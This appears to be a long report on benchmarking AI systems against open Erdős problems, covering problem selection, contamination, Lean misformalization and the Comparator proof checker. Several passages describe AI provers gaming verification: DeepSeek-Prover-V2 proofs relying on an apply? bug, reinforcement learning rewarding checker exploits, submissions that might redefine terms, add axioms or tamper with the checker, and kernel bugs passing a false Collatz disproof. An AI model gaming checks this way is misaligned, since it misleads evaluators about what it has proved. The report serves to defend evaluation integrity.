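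The solve rate, the share of attempted problems that were solved, can't be calculated from the register because it doesn't record how many problems AI systems attempted. If they had fully solved all 57 problems in the first row, the rate would be 95% if they had attempted 60 problems and 9.5% if they had attempted 600. Barreto and Price gave models whole batches of problems, and outsiders can't tell from the entries how many of those attempts failed. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that announcements of AI results often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and the overlap with earlier literature.

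Some developers report how many problems they tried, but success rates based on those figures can still mislead. Google DeepMind ran an AI system on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and human experts then evaluated its answers. According to Jiang and colleagues, the project addressed 13 problems, five with apparently new solutions and eight with solutions that already existed in the literature. A success rate of 13 in 700 would count finding an old paper as solving a problem. Five in 700 is a better measure, but the 700 include at least eight problems that were not really open. Quanta Magazine reports that the same project solved four problems and found old solutions to nine, which suggests how easily a result can be reclassified.

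OpenAI's October 2026 release raises a similar difficulty on a larger scale. The company reported posing about 4,000 problems, and its catalogue contained 719 manuscripts in 372 groups when Jiang and colleagues inspected it. Because a group can include supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs of one result, and because OpenAI selected what went into the catalogue, dividing 719 or 372 by 4,000 does not give a solve rate. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examined 50 claims of AI-assisted progress on open problems, 14 of them related to Erdős. It likewise declines to give a definitive count of problems solved.

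An evaluator can calculate a real solve rate by fixing a list of problems in advance and reporting every failure. How to interpret that rate depends on how many of the problems are hard and how many are merely neglected.

### Bloom's criticism and his selection

Bloom used to argue against treating his website as a benchmark because its problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort anyone has put into them. Many of those that AI systems solved were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician who worked with Google DeepMind on several Erdős problems, told Scientific American that researchers should test AI on problems of broader interest.

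Some AI solutions do not fit this description. Adamczewski and Bloom name three, to problems #90, #146 and #183, which were all famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved #90, the unit distance conjecture from 1946, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Epoch AI reports Bloom's estimate that AI had solved roughly three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. To address his own criticism, Bloom picked out in advance the open problems whose solutions might have a similar impact.

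Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems then open. They make 68 conjectures because the Hadwiger–Nelson problem gives three, one for each possible number of colours, and another problem gives two. He looked for the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting, and required that a solution, whether a proof or a disproof, would interest many people in the field and would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. He set no target for the number of problems and no upper limit on their difficulty. Many of the chosen problems carry large cash prizes, which Erdős offered for problems he considered hard or important, but Bloom also included problems without a prize and left out some with large ones.

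Where Erdős asked several versions of a question, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. This prevents a system from scoring by settling an easy variant. For example, in Google DeepMind's earlier run on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, the AI agent resolved nine statements but unambiguously settled only four problems.

Bloom also required the problems to be independent, meaning that solving one should not immediately solve another. The three Hadwiger–Nelson conjectures are a deliberate exception, since proving that the answer is 5 would disprove the conjectures that it is 6 or 7.

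Choosing the problems in advance protects the list against hindsight bias. Once a system has solved a problem, its developers have a reason to call it important, and sceptics have a reason to call it easy. Bloom had to commit to his list before he knew which problems would be solved.

### How far one person's list can be trusted

Bloom calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement" and expects that other mathematicians would have made different lists. He chose the 68 conjectures alone, whereas Epoch AI's Open Problems at least have an editorial board of three. Epoch AI could test his judgment by asking other specialists to choose independently from the same 652 problems. The overlap between their lists and his would help show whether his list reflects a shared view of what is hard or mostly his own taste.

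Another check would be how quickly the chosen problems are resolved. By October 29, about two months after the list's release, 17 conjectures, a quarter of the list, had been resolved. It is hard to judge whether that is fast for a list of the hardest problems without a comparable figure for the 587 open problems that Bloom left out. Even that comparison would be rough, since the benchmark attracts attention to the problems on it.

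The length of a proof can also mislead readers about a problem's difficulty. One of the 68 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture about trees in networks, which one collection of Erdős's problems called among the most tantalizing in its field. Its proof fits into a paragraph, but many mathematicians had worked on the conjecture and proved special cases without finding that argument, so it does not belong in the same class as #728. For a test of ability beyond expert level, the failure of those experts matters more than the length of the proof.

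Bloom's taste is most visible in the seven problems about Sidon sets. A Sidon set is a set of numbers in which no two different pairs have the same sum, where a number may be paired with itself. The set {1, 2, 5, 7} qualifies, but {1, 2, 3} does not, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. One problem asks how large a Sidon set of whole numbers up to N can be. Others ask how many of the first N squares, or of the first N cubes, can form one.

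Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, so a single insight into these sets could in principle raise a score by about ten percentage points. Adamczewski and Bloom say that it would be very surprising if one insight settled all seven, but it is much easier to imagine one settling some of them. Proofs often help with problems that they do not immediately solve, as the argument for #728 helped with #729 and #401. Similarly, Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used techniques related to the disproof of the unit distance conjecture to disprove the real-number version of the sum-product conjecture. That conjecture says that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products, and the version for whole numbers is one of the 68. The conjectures are therefore not independent trials, which affects how much uncertainty to attach to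 a score.

The list also covers only a small part of mathematics. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had not done anything interesting in category theory, which studies how mathematical structures relate to one another. A high score on the 68 conjectures would be weak evidence of AI ability in a field like that.

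To enter the test, a conjecture must also be expressible in Lean using Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. This requirement probably excludes few Erdős problems, because most concern whole numbers, networks or points in a plane. It would matter much more to an evaluator who wanted to cover all of mathematics.

### Degrees of contamination

Contamination usually means that the solution to a test problem was in a system's training data, so the system could repeat it from memory. Adamczewski and Bloom instead describe a spectrum. At one end, a system reproduces an existing solution. This was a risk with problems #333 and #397, whose solutions were available long before the AI proofs. A system may also adapt a published method to a neighbouring question, as happened with #728. Further along, it may combine ideas that nobody had successfully combined before, as in the unit distance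 disproof, which used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics.

Copying a solution is not evidence of the ability to solve unsolved problems. Solving a problem by combining known techniques, as professional mathematicians do all the time, still counts as evidence unless the combination was so obvious that only neglect can explain why nobody had tried it. Experts may need a long time to decide which of these an AI has done.

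Choosing open problems rules out copying only if the problems really are open. Famous problems are safer, since specialists would probably know of an existing solution and have probably tried the obvious combinations of methods. For obscure problems, an evaluator can search for old solutions before fixing the list, using AI systems, which are good at this. Google's Gemini, for instance, found the answer to problem #1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper.

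A literature search cannot rule out that an AI's solution drew on unpublished work. Liu reports that after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

### Dropping problems after they are solved

Because all 68 conjectures were open in August 2026, a system whose training data end before then cannot have memorized a solution. During the test, the systems have no internet access, only an offline collection of mathematical papers from 2022 or earlier. But once a solution becomes public, later models may be trained on it.

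Epoch AI's remedy is to drop every conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends) and compare all models on the rest. A cutoff of October 29 would remove 17 conjectures and leave 51.

The 51 remaining conjectures are likely to be harder on average, because easier ones tend to be solved first. A model that solves 10% of them may therefore be considerably stronger than one that solved 10% of the original 68. New problems from the same website could bring the list back to its original size, but they would probably be easier, because Bloom has already taken the ones he considered hardest and most interesting.

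Comparing all models on the same reduced list avoids this difficulty but can bias the results against older models. Suppose ten conjectures are equally hard, and two equally good models each have an even chance of solving any one of them. The older model solves five, its proofs become public, and the evaluator drops those five. The older model then scores zero on the remaining five, while the newer model would solve two or three on average, so the newer model wrongly appears better.

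The evaluator can correct this by running the older model again on the remaining conjectures, where it will probably also solve two or three. Such luck does affect results in practice. For example, GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three attempts.

Even with fresh runs, the comparison is not perfectly fair. The published proof of a dropped conjecture may contain a method that also works on one of the remaining conjectures, and only the newer model can have learned that method in training. Using a published method is legitimate mathematics, but part of the newer model's advantage then comes from the growth of the literature.

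Failures on the dropped conjectures remain useful. Epoch AI points out that if a later model cannot solve a conjecture that an earlier one solved, the later model is presumably weaker at mathematics, since contamination could only have helped it.

### Other ways to choose problems

Bloom's method produces a short list of problems, of which most systems solve few or none. Adamczewski's test, OEIS Open, instead uses 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the conjectures' mathematical significance as uncertain. First Proof, a project by a group of research mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but not published.

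| Selection rule | Example | What a solve means | What a failure means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and hard | FrontierMath Erdős, 68 conjectures | The system did something that experts had tried and failed to do | Very little, since the problem may be far out of reach | Scores can stay at zero for a long time |
| Obscure and numerous | OEIS Open, 492 conjectures | The system proved something new that an expert might have found easy | Little for a single problem, whose difficulty nobody knows | Many problems may be open only through neglect |
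| Recently solved but unpublished | First Proof, ten problems per batch | The system matched something that at least one expert had done | The system fell short of a known expert result | The supply is small, and solutions can leak |

A large collection of obscure conjectures probably contains problems at many levels of difficulty, so it can separate systems that would all score zero on Bloom's list and can show progress earlier. But a rising score might mean only that systems are getting better at solving neglected questions, and an evaluator would need experts to look at the solved problems to find out whether any had been hard.

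Problems from unpublished research are known to have solutions, and their contributors know roughly how hard those solutions were to find. But they are not above-expert tasks, because an expert has already solved them. They also work as tests only if the contributor has kept the solution private. The First Proof team checked that language models had not already learned the answers to its first ten problems, but a partial proof of one was soon found online. Martin Hairer, the mathematician who contributed that problem, had overlooked the proof in an archived copy of his website.

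## Stating the problem in Lean and the errors this brings

After an evaluator chooses an open problem, someone has to state it in Lean. A misformalization can turn a famous conjecture into a statement that is easy or impossible to prove, and the error is hard to spot because nobody has a proof to test the statement against.

### From prose to Lean

Whoever writes the statement has to decide what kind of object each letter stands for, such as a natural number or a fraction. Every concept needs a definition, either from Mathlib or written for the purpose. They also have to spell out conditions that mathematicians leave to common sense, and put "for every" and "there exists" in the right order.

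In much of modern mathematics, missing definitions are the main obstacle. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, rated 207 recent papers from that journal by how hard their main results would be to state in Lean. Mathlib already had all the definitions needed for 40 papers, while 30 relied on concepts that would take a major research project to formalize. The team wrote 50 statements by hand over ten months.

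Autoformalization is much faster. Typically, a language model drafts the Lean text and revises it in response to Lean's error messages until the file compiles. But a file that compiles can still misstate the problem. For instance, if the model mistypes a variable's name, Lean may treat the typo as a new variable and accept the file. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends switching off the feature that does this.

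Adamczewski and Bloom took or adapted 50 of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection. They produced the other 18 by autoformalization. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website and has formalized a theorem of his own, checked each of these 18 against the original problem.

If a theorem already has a proof, formalizing the proof also tests the Lean statement. When the statement lacks a necessary condition, the proof fails at the step that uses it. When the statement is too weak, much of the proof turns out to be unnecessary. An open problem has no known proof to test the statement in this way. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three faulty statements in a Lean library for statistics. The AI agent trying to prove them missed the faults in several rounds of review, and it kept failing and restructuring its proofs until a person constructed counterexamples.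 *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking the statement after repeated failure, but everyone expects repeated failure on an open problem, so it does not raise suspicion there.

### An open problem made trivial

As explained earlier, the Erdős–Straus conjecture becomes trivial without the symbol ℚ, because Lean then rounds every division down. Here is the broken version with a complete proof:

```lean
theorem erdos_242_broken (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
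    ∃ (x : ℕ) (y : ℕ) (z : ℕ),
      1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  by_cases h : n ≤ 4
  · exact ⟨1, 2, 3, by interval_cases n <;> norm_num⟩
  · have h0 : 4 / n = 0 := Nat.div_eq_of_lt (by omega)
    exact ⟨2, 3, 4, by simp [h0]⟩
```

The proof uses the values 1, 2 and 3 when n is 3 or 4, and the values 2, 3 and 4 for every larger n. It is four lines long and would count as a solution to a problem that has been open for decades.

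The symbol also has to be in the right place. If Lean divides natural numbers before converting the result to a fraction, the remainder is lost.

Rounding is one of several conventions that can surprise a mathematician. Lean requires a function to return a value for every input, so the library has to assign values to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list three examples: 2/0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0 in the real numbers, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. These conventions are consistent, and errors arise when someone writes a statement without accounting for them.

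### Three levels of error

Google DeepMind released Formal Conjectures in May 2025. It now holds 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures, 2,923 are solved problems, and 2,994 are simpler supporting statements. One problem can have several statements, because contributors also state variants and special cases. *Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 misformalizations that contributors have corrected, according to where the fault arose. At the translation level, the prose is clear but the Lean version misstates the problem. At the underspecified level, the prose is accurate but leaves something out. At the source level, the prose itself does not express what its author meant.

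| Level | Type of error | Corrected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation, such as a dropped condition or a wrong "for every" | 140 (48%) |
| Translation | Semantic, such as overlooking that Lean counts 0 as a natural number | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Syntactic, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 (3%) |
| Underspecified | A convention that the text takes for granted | 23 (8%) |
| Source | A change that crept in as people repeated the problem | 15 (5%) |
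| Source | A mathematical mistake in the original | 1 (less than 1%) |

These figures describe the errors people found, which may differ from those that remain. The total also depends on how the errors are counted. Browning and colleagues give 511 merged fixes for the same collection in early October 2026.

One example of a translation error is a Lean definition meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required every coefficient to be odd, but Mathlib gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of the variable, and the coefficients above the highest power that occurs are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition.

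Problem #978 is an example of how much a prose statement can leave out. It is about polynomials f of degree k that do not factor into simpler polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The original question was whether, for infinitely many n, f(n) is "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it.

Taken literally, the answer is no, for two uninteresting reasons. If k = 3, then k − 2 = 1, so f(n) would need to have no prime factors at all. Only 1 and −1 have none, and a cubic polynomial takes those values at most six times. For larger k, some polynomials have a fixed factor in all their values. An example of degree 5 is

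f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

This polynomial does not factor, but the product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 8, so f(n) is too. Since 8 is 2³ and k − 2 is 3, no value of f(n) qualifies.

The corrected problem therefore requires that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides every value of f. *Formal Conjectures* reports that getting this right took several attempts. An early Lean version from Google DeepMind still allowed k = 3. The version in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* excludes that case, but its condition on fixed factors uses the exponent k − 1 instead of k − 2. The polynomial above satisfies this condition, because f(0) = 8 and no prime raised to the fourth power divides 8. That version is therefore false as a general claim, but the counterexample has no bearing on the corrected problem.

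The one mathematical mistake counted at the source level is in #728, the problem about factorials that Barreto solved with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. The original text required a and b to be larger than some fixed fraction of n but set no upper limit. Taking a = b = n then makes a! × b! and n! × (a + b − n)! equal, and a + b exceeds n by n, far more than the problem requires. The corrected version caps this excess at a multiple of log n, which also keeps a and b well below n.

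Even papers in the *Annals*, one of the most prestigious journals in mathematics, have such gaps. While formalizing their 50 theorems from the journal, Browning and colleagues found seven papers with missing assumptions that made the published theorem false. Nearly all the slips were trivial. One theorem fails when a quantity equals 1, because the quantity's logarithm is then 0. A human reader would probably never notice this case, but a system searching for any valid disproof could use it.

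### Problems #124 and #741

In late November 2025, Aristotle proved the Lean statement of problem #124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

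The Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis weakens a theorem because the proof has to cover fewer cases. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof did not use the hypothesis, so the error was harmless.

The prose version had a more serious fault. In two of the three papers where he posed the problem, Erdős left out a condition that makes it difficult. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result. Aristotle solved the problem as written, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe it as having exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. An evaluator who counts this as a solved Erdős problem is crediting Aristotle for finding a gap in the wording.

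Problem #741 depends on the meaning of the word "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. More exactly, it is the value that the share among the numbers up to N approaches as N grows, but the share may never settle on one value. For numbers that begin with the digit 1, the share is 1/9 at N = 99, rises to 111/199 at N = 199, and falls back to 1/9 at N = 999. As N grows, it keeps swinging between 1/9 and about 5/9. Mathematicians call 1/9 the set's lower density and 5/9 its upper density, and say that the set has no exact density.

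The first part of #741 used "density" without specifying which kind. Google DeepMind's AI agent disproved the version with exact density and proved the version with upper density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the version with lower density is still open. A formalizer could not have found the right version by being more careful with Lean, because that choice belongs to whoever decides what the problem is. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom made such choices before the systems ran.

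### False solves and impossible tasks

A misformalization can raise or lower a score. It creates a false solve when the formal statement is much easier than the real problem, as in the version of Erdős–Straus without ℚ. Contradictory assumptions have the same effect, because anything follows from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, where one statement assumed that no number below N was a period of a certain sequence. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the assumption could never hold and the theorem was trivially true.

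Problems that require an answer as well as a proof have their own loopholes. If the task is to determine which numbers have a property P, a system could answer "the set of numbers that have property P" and prove that this is correct. *Sage* (2026) describes this loophole and a similar one for yes-or-no questions. If the question of whether a statement Q is true is formalized as "Q or not Q", one of Lean's standard results proves it in a single step without showing which is true.

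FrontierMath Erdős avoids both traps by requiring a proof of the conjecture or of its negation. The Formal Conjectures statement of the Hadwiger–Nelson problem left the number of colours for the solver to fill in, so Adamczewski and Bloom split the problem into three conjectures to meet this requirement.

Other errors make a task impossible, or at least harder than intended. If an overlooked case makes the formal statement false, no system can prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured this effect by running two AI provers on 20 faulty problems from existing tests. Neither prover solved any as originally written. After the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two.

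If a test also accepts disproofs, a statement made false by the same fault may instead be the easiest task on the list, since one overlooked case is enough to refute it.

| Fault in the formal statement | Test that accepts only proofs | Test that also accepts disproofs |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker than the real problem | False solve | False solve |
| Contradictory assumptions | False solve | False solve |
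| False because of an overlooked case | Impossible task | False solve |
| Stronger than the real problem, and still open | Harder task | Harder task |

Accepting disproofs keeps false conjectures in the test as fair tasks, but it also makes overlooked cases more dangerous.

The best figures on how often these faults occur in Formal Conjectures come from an audit of 100 of its statements, which found 14 that did not match the intended problem. Seven differed in minor ways and were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. *Formal Conjectures* calls 14% a lower bound and concludes that the effect on its reported scores was minimal.

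That conclusion is reasonable for those scores, but the 14% is not an estimate for open problems, because none of the 100 statements was an open conjecture. Half were tests, textbook results or other supporting statements. Most such statements in the collection already have formal proofs, which would have exposed many errors, so the error rate among open conjectures could well be higher.

Older tests did worse. *Ground False* examined 367 statements from ProofNet, a set of university-level exercises, and found that 104 were false and a further 100 were unfaithful in other ways. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five tests, including ProofNet. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. Several versions share the same problems, so these totals may count the same error more than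 once. Half of the 398 were cases in one test, ProverBench, where files assumed something as an axiom.

### Rare errors matter most on hard tests

A small share of faulty statements can ruin a test if genuine solutions are also rare. Suppose a system can solve 1% of a large set of properly stated open problems, and that 2% of the formal statements have a trivial loophole that the system always finds.

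Suppose 100 of 5,000 problems have a loophole and produce false solves, and the system solves 1% of the remaining 4,900, which is 49. Then only 49 of its 149 accepted proofs, or about a third, are genuine.

Now suppose that a stronger system can solve 30% of the properly stated problems. It produces 1,470 genuine proofs and the same 100 false solves, so about 94% of its accepted proofs are genuine. In general, if s is the share of sound problems that the system solves and e is the share of statements with a loophole, the genuine share of accepted proofs is

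(1 − e)s / ((1 − e)s + e).

The Lean kernel checks proofs equally well for textbook exercises and famous conjectures, but a test of conjectures yields fewer genuine solutions to outnumber the false ones. An error rate that an evaluator could ignore on the exercises can therefore account for most of the apparent successes on the conjectures.

If 2% of statements had such loopholes, there would be about a 75% chance that a list of 68 contained at least one. But in the first results on FrontierMath Erdős, four of the five systems solved none of the 68 conjectures. Any strong system should be able to find a trivial loophole, so the list probably has none, although it could still contain a loophole that takes real skill to find.

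### Catching errors

One easy way to catch such errors is to prove simple facts about each new definition. For example, trying to prove that the polynomial x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition at once. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are checks of this kind, and 98% of those have proofs.

Such tests catch only the errors somebody thinks to test for. For the Erdős–Straus conjecture, an obvious test is the known solution for n = 5, with denominators 2, 4 and 20. The broken version passes because both sides round down to 0. It also passes another sensible test, that n = 2 should have no solution, because 4/2 is 2 and the right-hand side is never more than 1. To catch the error, the author would have to check that a wrong answer fails, for instance that 2, 3 and 4 do not work for n = 5.

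Along with the general conjecture, contributors also state special cases that mathematicians have already settled. If somebody disproves one of these in Lean, a definition must be wrong. This check catches only errors that affect the special case, which may not include an overlooked exception such as k = 3 in problem #978.

AI systems can search for errors that nobody anticipated. Google DeepMind runs AlphaProof, its theorem-proving system, on new submissions and regularly on the whole collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs. *The Formal Conjectures repo* (Firsching, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that a problem has probably been misstated if the formal statement or its negation is trivially provable. In one case, AlphaProof used the numbers 10003 and 10005 to refute a remark attached to problem #730. These runs are well suited to finding trivial loopholes, the kind that affected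 the calculation above. But a loophole too hard for AlphaProof will survive until a stronger system finds it and appears to have solved the problem. The runs also cannot detect a statement that differs from the intended problem but is just as hard to prove.

Expert review can catch differences of that kind. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution to Formal Conjectures, and outside experts audited the first set before its release. But reviewers still miss many errors. Browning and colleagues wrote and reviewed their 50 statements by hand, then had AI models audit them, and the models found mistakes in 11. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of human reviewers accepted at least three textbook statements that Lean later showed to be unfaithful.

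AI review also misses some errors and raises false alarms, which can be a burden. The two-stage AI review in *Beyond Compilation* missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to check 92 problems for specific types of error, it found 91% of the known errors, but about three out of four of its warnings were wrong. Newer models may do better, and a specialist can dismiss a false alarm much faster than find a hidden error unaided. Using people and AI systems together seems to work best. Browning and colleagues fixed what the AI audit found before publishing their statements, and they know of no further misformalizations since. By early October 2026, AI systems had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50, and this work had a fair chance of exposing any remaining loopholes.

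The last defence is to inspect each solution by hand and work out why the proof succeeds, in particular whether it relies on rounding, a boundary case such as n = 0, or assumptions that contradict each other. If the proof ignores one of the hypotheses, as in problem #124, the inspector can delete that hypothesis and run the proof again. Many loopholes are obvious at this stage because the proof avoids everything that made the problem hard. A short proof is suspicious but not necessarily wrong, since the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture also fits into a paragraph.

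It helps if the statement was public before anyone claimed a solution, because the claimant could not have adjusted it to fit the proof. OpenAI, for example, used the existing statement in Formal Conjectures for its Navier–Stokes result. When an inspection reveals a misformalization, the maintainers correct it in the next numbered version and leave the old version unchanged. Researchers can still compare scores on the old version, but the error still affects those scores.

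A failed attempt leaves no proof to read, so nobody inspects it in this way. An error that makes a task harder or impossible can therefore remain in a test for years. On a list where most attempts fail, the flawed task looks the same as a difficult problem.

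## Checking that a submitted proof is genuine

A Lean file can compile without errors and contain no `sorry`, yet prove a different theorem from the one the evaluator posed. For example, an evaluator might give an AI system a correct formal statement of the Erdős–Straus conjecture and get back a file with a theorem called `erdos_242`. If the system dropped the symbol ℚ when it copied the statement, the altered theorem can be proved in four lines, and Lean correctly accepts that proof.

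The evaluator therefore has to compare the submission with the original statement in a way that the submission cannot interfere with. FrontierMath Erdős uses a program called Comparator for this. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, first built the program for a series of AI mathematics competitions, where entrants had a reason to look for loopholes.

### Why compiling is not enough

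The Lean Language Reference describes four checks, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it adds | What the evaluator still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles without errors or warnings | Catches gaps in the theorem's own proof and honest bugs in tactics | The supporting files are complete and add no false axioms |
| Lean prints the theorem's axioms | Catches gaps and extra axioms in the supporting files | The authors are honest |
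| lean4checker sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches theorems that somebody added without a kernel check | Nobody has tampered with the computer or with how Lean reads the statement |
| Comparator | Catches tampering of that kind | The trusted statement, the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox |

The first check is usually enough for mathematicians working on their own proofs. The manual recommends the last one for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

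Checking that a submitted proof is genuine is sensible even if the AI system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Developers often train theorem provers by reinforcement learning, which rewards the system whenever a checker accepts its output. If the system earns rewards by exploiting a bug in the checker, training will make it exploit the bug more often.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an apparent case of this. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a tactic called `apply?` could appear to succeed even though no finished theorem had passed the kernel. At least three of the proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Tests that don't use Lean have the same problem, as the rule-breaking answers in HorizonMath showed.

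### Following a submission through Comparator

The evaluator starts with a trusted file that states the theorem and has a `sorry` in place of the proof. The system must return a file with the same theorem and a complete proof.

In FrontierMath Erdős, the system works in one container (a sealed-off environment on a computer) and Comparator runs in another. Neither has network access. The system fully controls its container, so it could alter its copy of Mathlib or of the statement. But only the text of its submission leaves the container, and Comparator checks that text against clean copies.

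A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. Such a program might overwrite the trusted statement or record a false verdict. Comparator therefore compiles the submission in a sandbox that tightly restricts which files a program can change, and produces its verdict outside the sandbox. It also converts the compiled proof to a plainer format before reading it, because loading a maliciously built file directly could itself be dangerous.

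The statement of the submitted theorem must be identical to the trusted one. This rules out theorems that only resemble the conjecture, such as the version of Erdős–Straus without ℚ.

Every definition the statement depends on must also match the original. Otherwise a submission could keep the wording of a conjecture about Sidon sets, redefine "Sidon set" to make the statement easier to prove, and so prove a different theorem.

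The system may introduce any other definitions it needs for the proof, since these cannot change what the theorem says. In *Lean Atlas*, Yanahama and Sannai (2026) found that one main theorem in a Lean project on Brownian motion rested on 227 of the project's own definitions and theorems. Only 14 of these could affect the theorem's meaning, so a person who wants to know what it says can skip the rest.

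Comparator rejects any proof that uses an axiom the evaluator has not permitted, and FrontierMath Erdős permits only Lean's three standard axioms. Without this rule, a system could declare the conjecture itself as an axiom and cite it as the proof.

The rule also excludes a legitimate shortcut. Lean can run a long calculation as compiled code and accept the result, which is often much faster than running it in the kernel. But the proof then depends on the whole compiler being correct, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. Lean records the shortcut as an additional axiom, so Comparator rejects the proof.

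Some Lean users would occasionally allow a proof to add an axiom. Rute (2025) could imagine a proof that assumes one important earlier result because it is too hard to verify in Lean, although he thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Adamczewski and Bloom allow no added axioms, so if a system needs a result that isn't in Mathlib, it has to prove it.

**Replaying the proof.** Finally, Comparator runs the whole submission through the kernel again. Lean's programming features can add a theorem to a file's results without a kernel check, and a faulty tactic can produce an invalid chain of steps. The replay catches both because it ignores what happened when Lean compiled the file. It should also catch errors like the `apply?` bug, since a theorem that never reached the kernel has no proof to replay. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, list that bug among the problems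 that Comparator does not address.

An older program, SafeVerify, makes similar checks. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used it to grade attempts on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, then rechecked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator. SafeVerify had accepted proofs of 147 conjectures. Comparator rejected the proofs of five of these, whose Lean statements all had an unusual defect, and accepted proofs of two others that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. This lowered the total to 144 and the score from 30% to 29%. The choice of checker therefore made little difference to the result, though the two could still share a weakness, since both rely on Lean's kernel.

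### What the evaluator still has to trust

Adamczewski and Bloom say they still trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. The sandbox depends on the operating system and hardware. Lean's instructions for running Comparator include a safeguard against a known vulnerability in the current sandbox program. A later version of Linux is due to fix the vulnerability.

The trusted file must also be correct. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, which preserves conversations among Lean users, one participant suggested extracting this file automatically from an AI system's work so that people would have less to read. Another called this an easy trap, because the check assumes that the file is right. FrontierMath Erdős faces a similar risk with the 18 statements that an AI system formalized, which is why Bloom's review of them matters.

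### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug is an error that allows the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug makes every conjecture provable, since anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed several in the summer of 2026, and AI systems helped find many of them.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program to run in the same process as the Lean kernel. Comparator keeps submitted programs away from the kernel, so the bug did not affect it.

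The next bug let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture pass the kernel. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was produced with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`, on July 25. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the disproof hid an invalid expression there. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that this bug could be exploited even when an evaluator used Comparator.

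The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda did inspect the part that the kernel missed, but an unrelated bug made it accept this expression. Somebody else had already reported the nanoda bug, and the current version was safe, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

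On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour. They then looked for related faults, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists another soundness bug that affected Comparator.

In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. Nanoda also had one of these bugs. Another occurred only on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, where a counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data.

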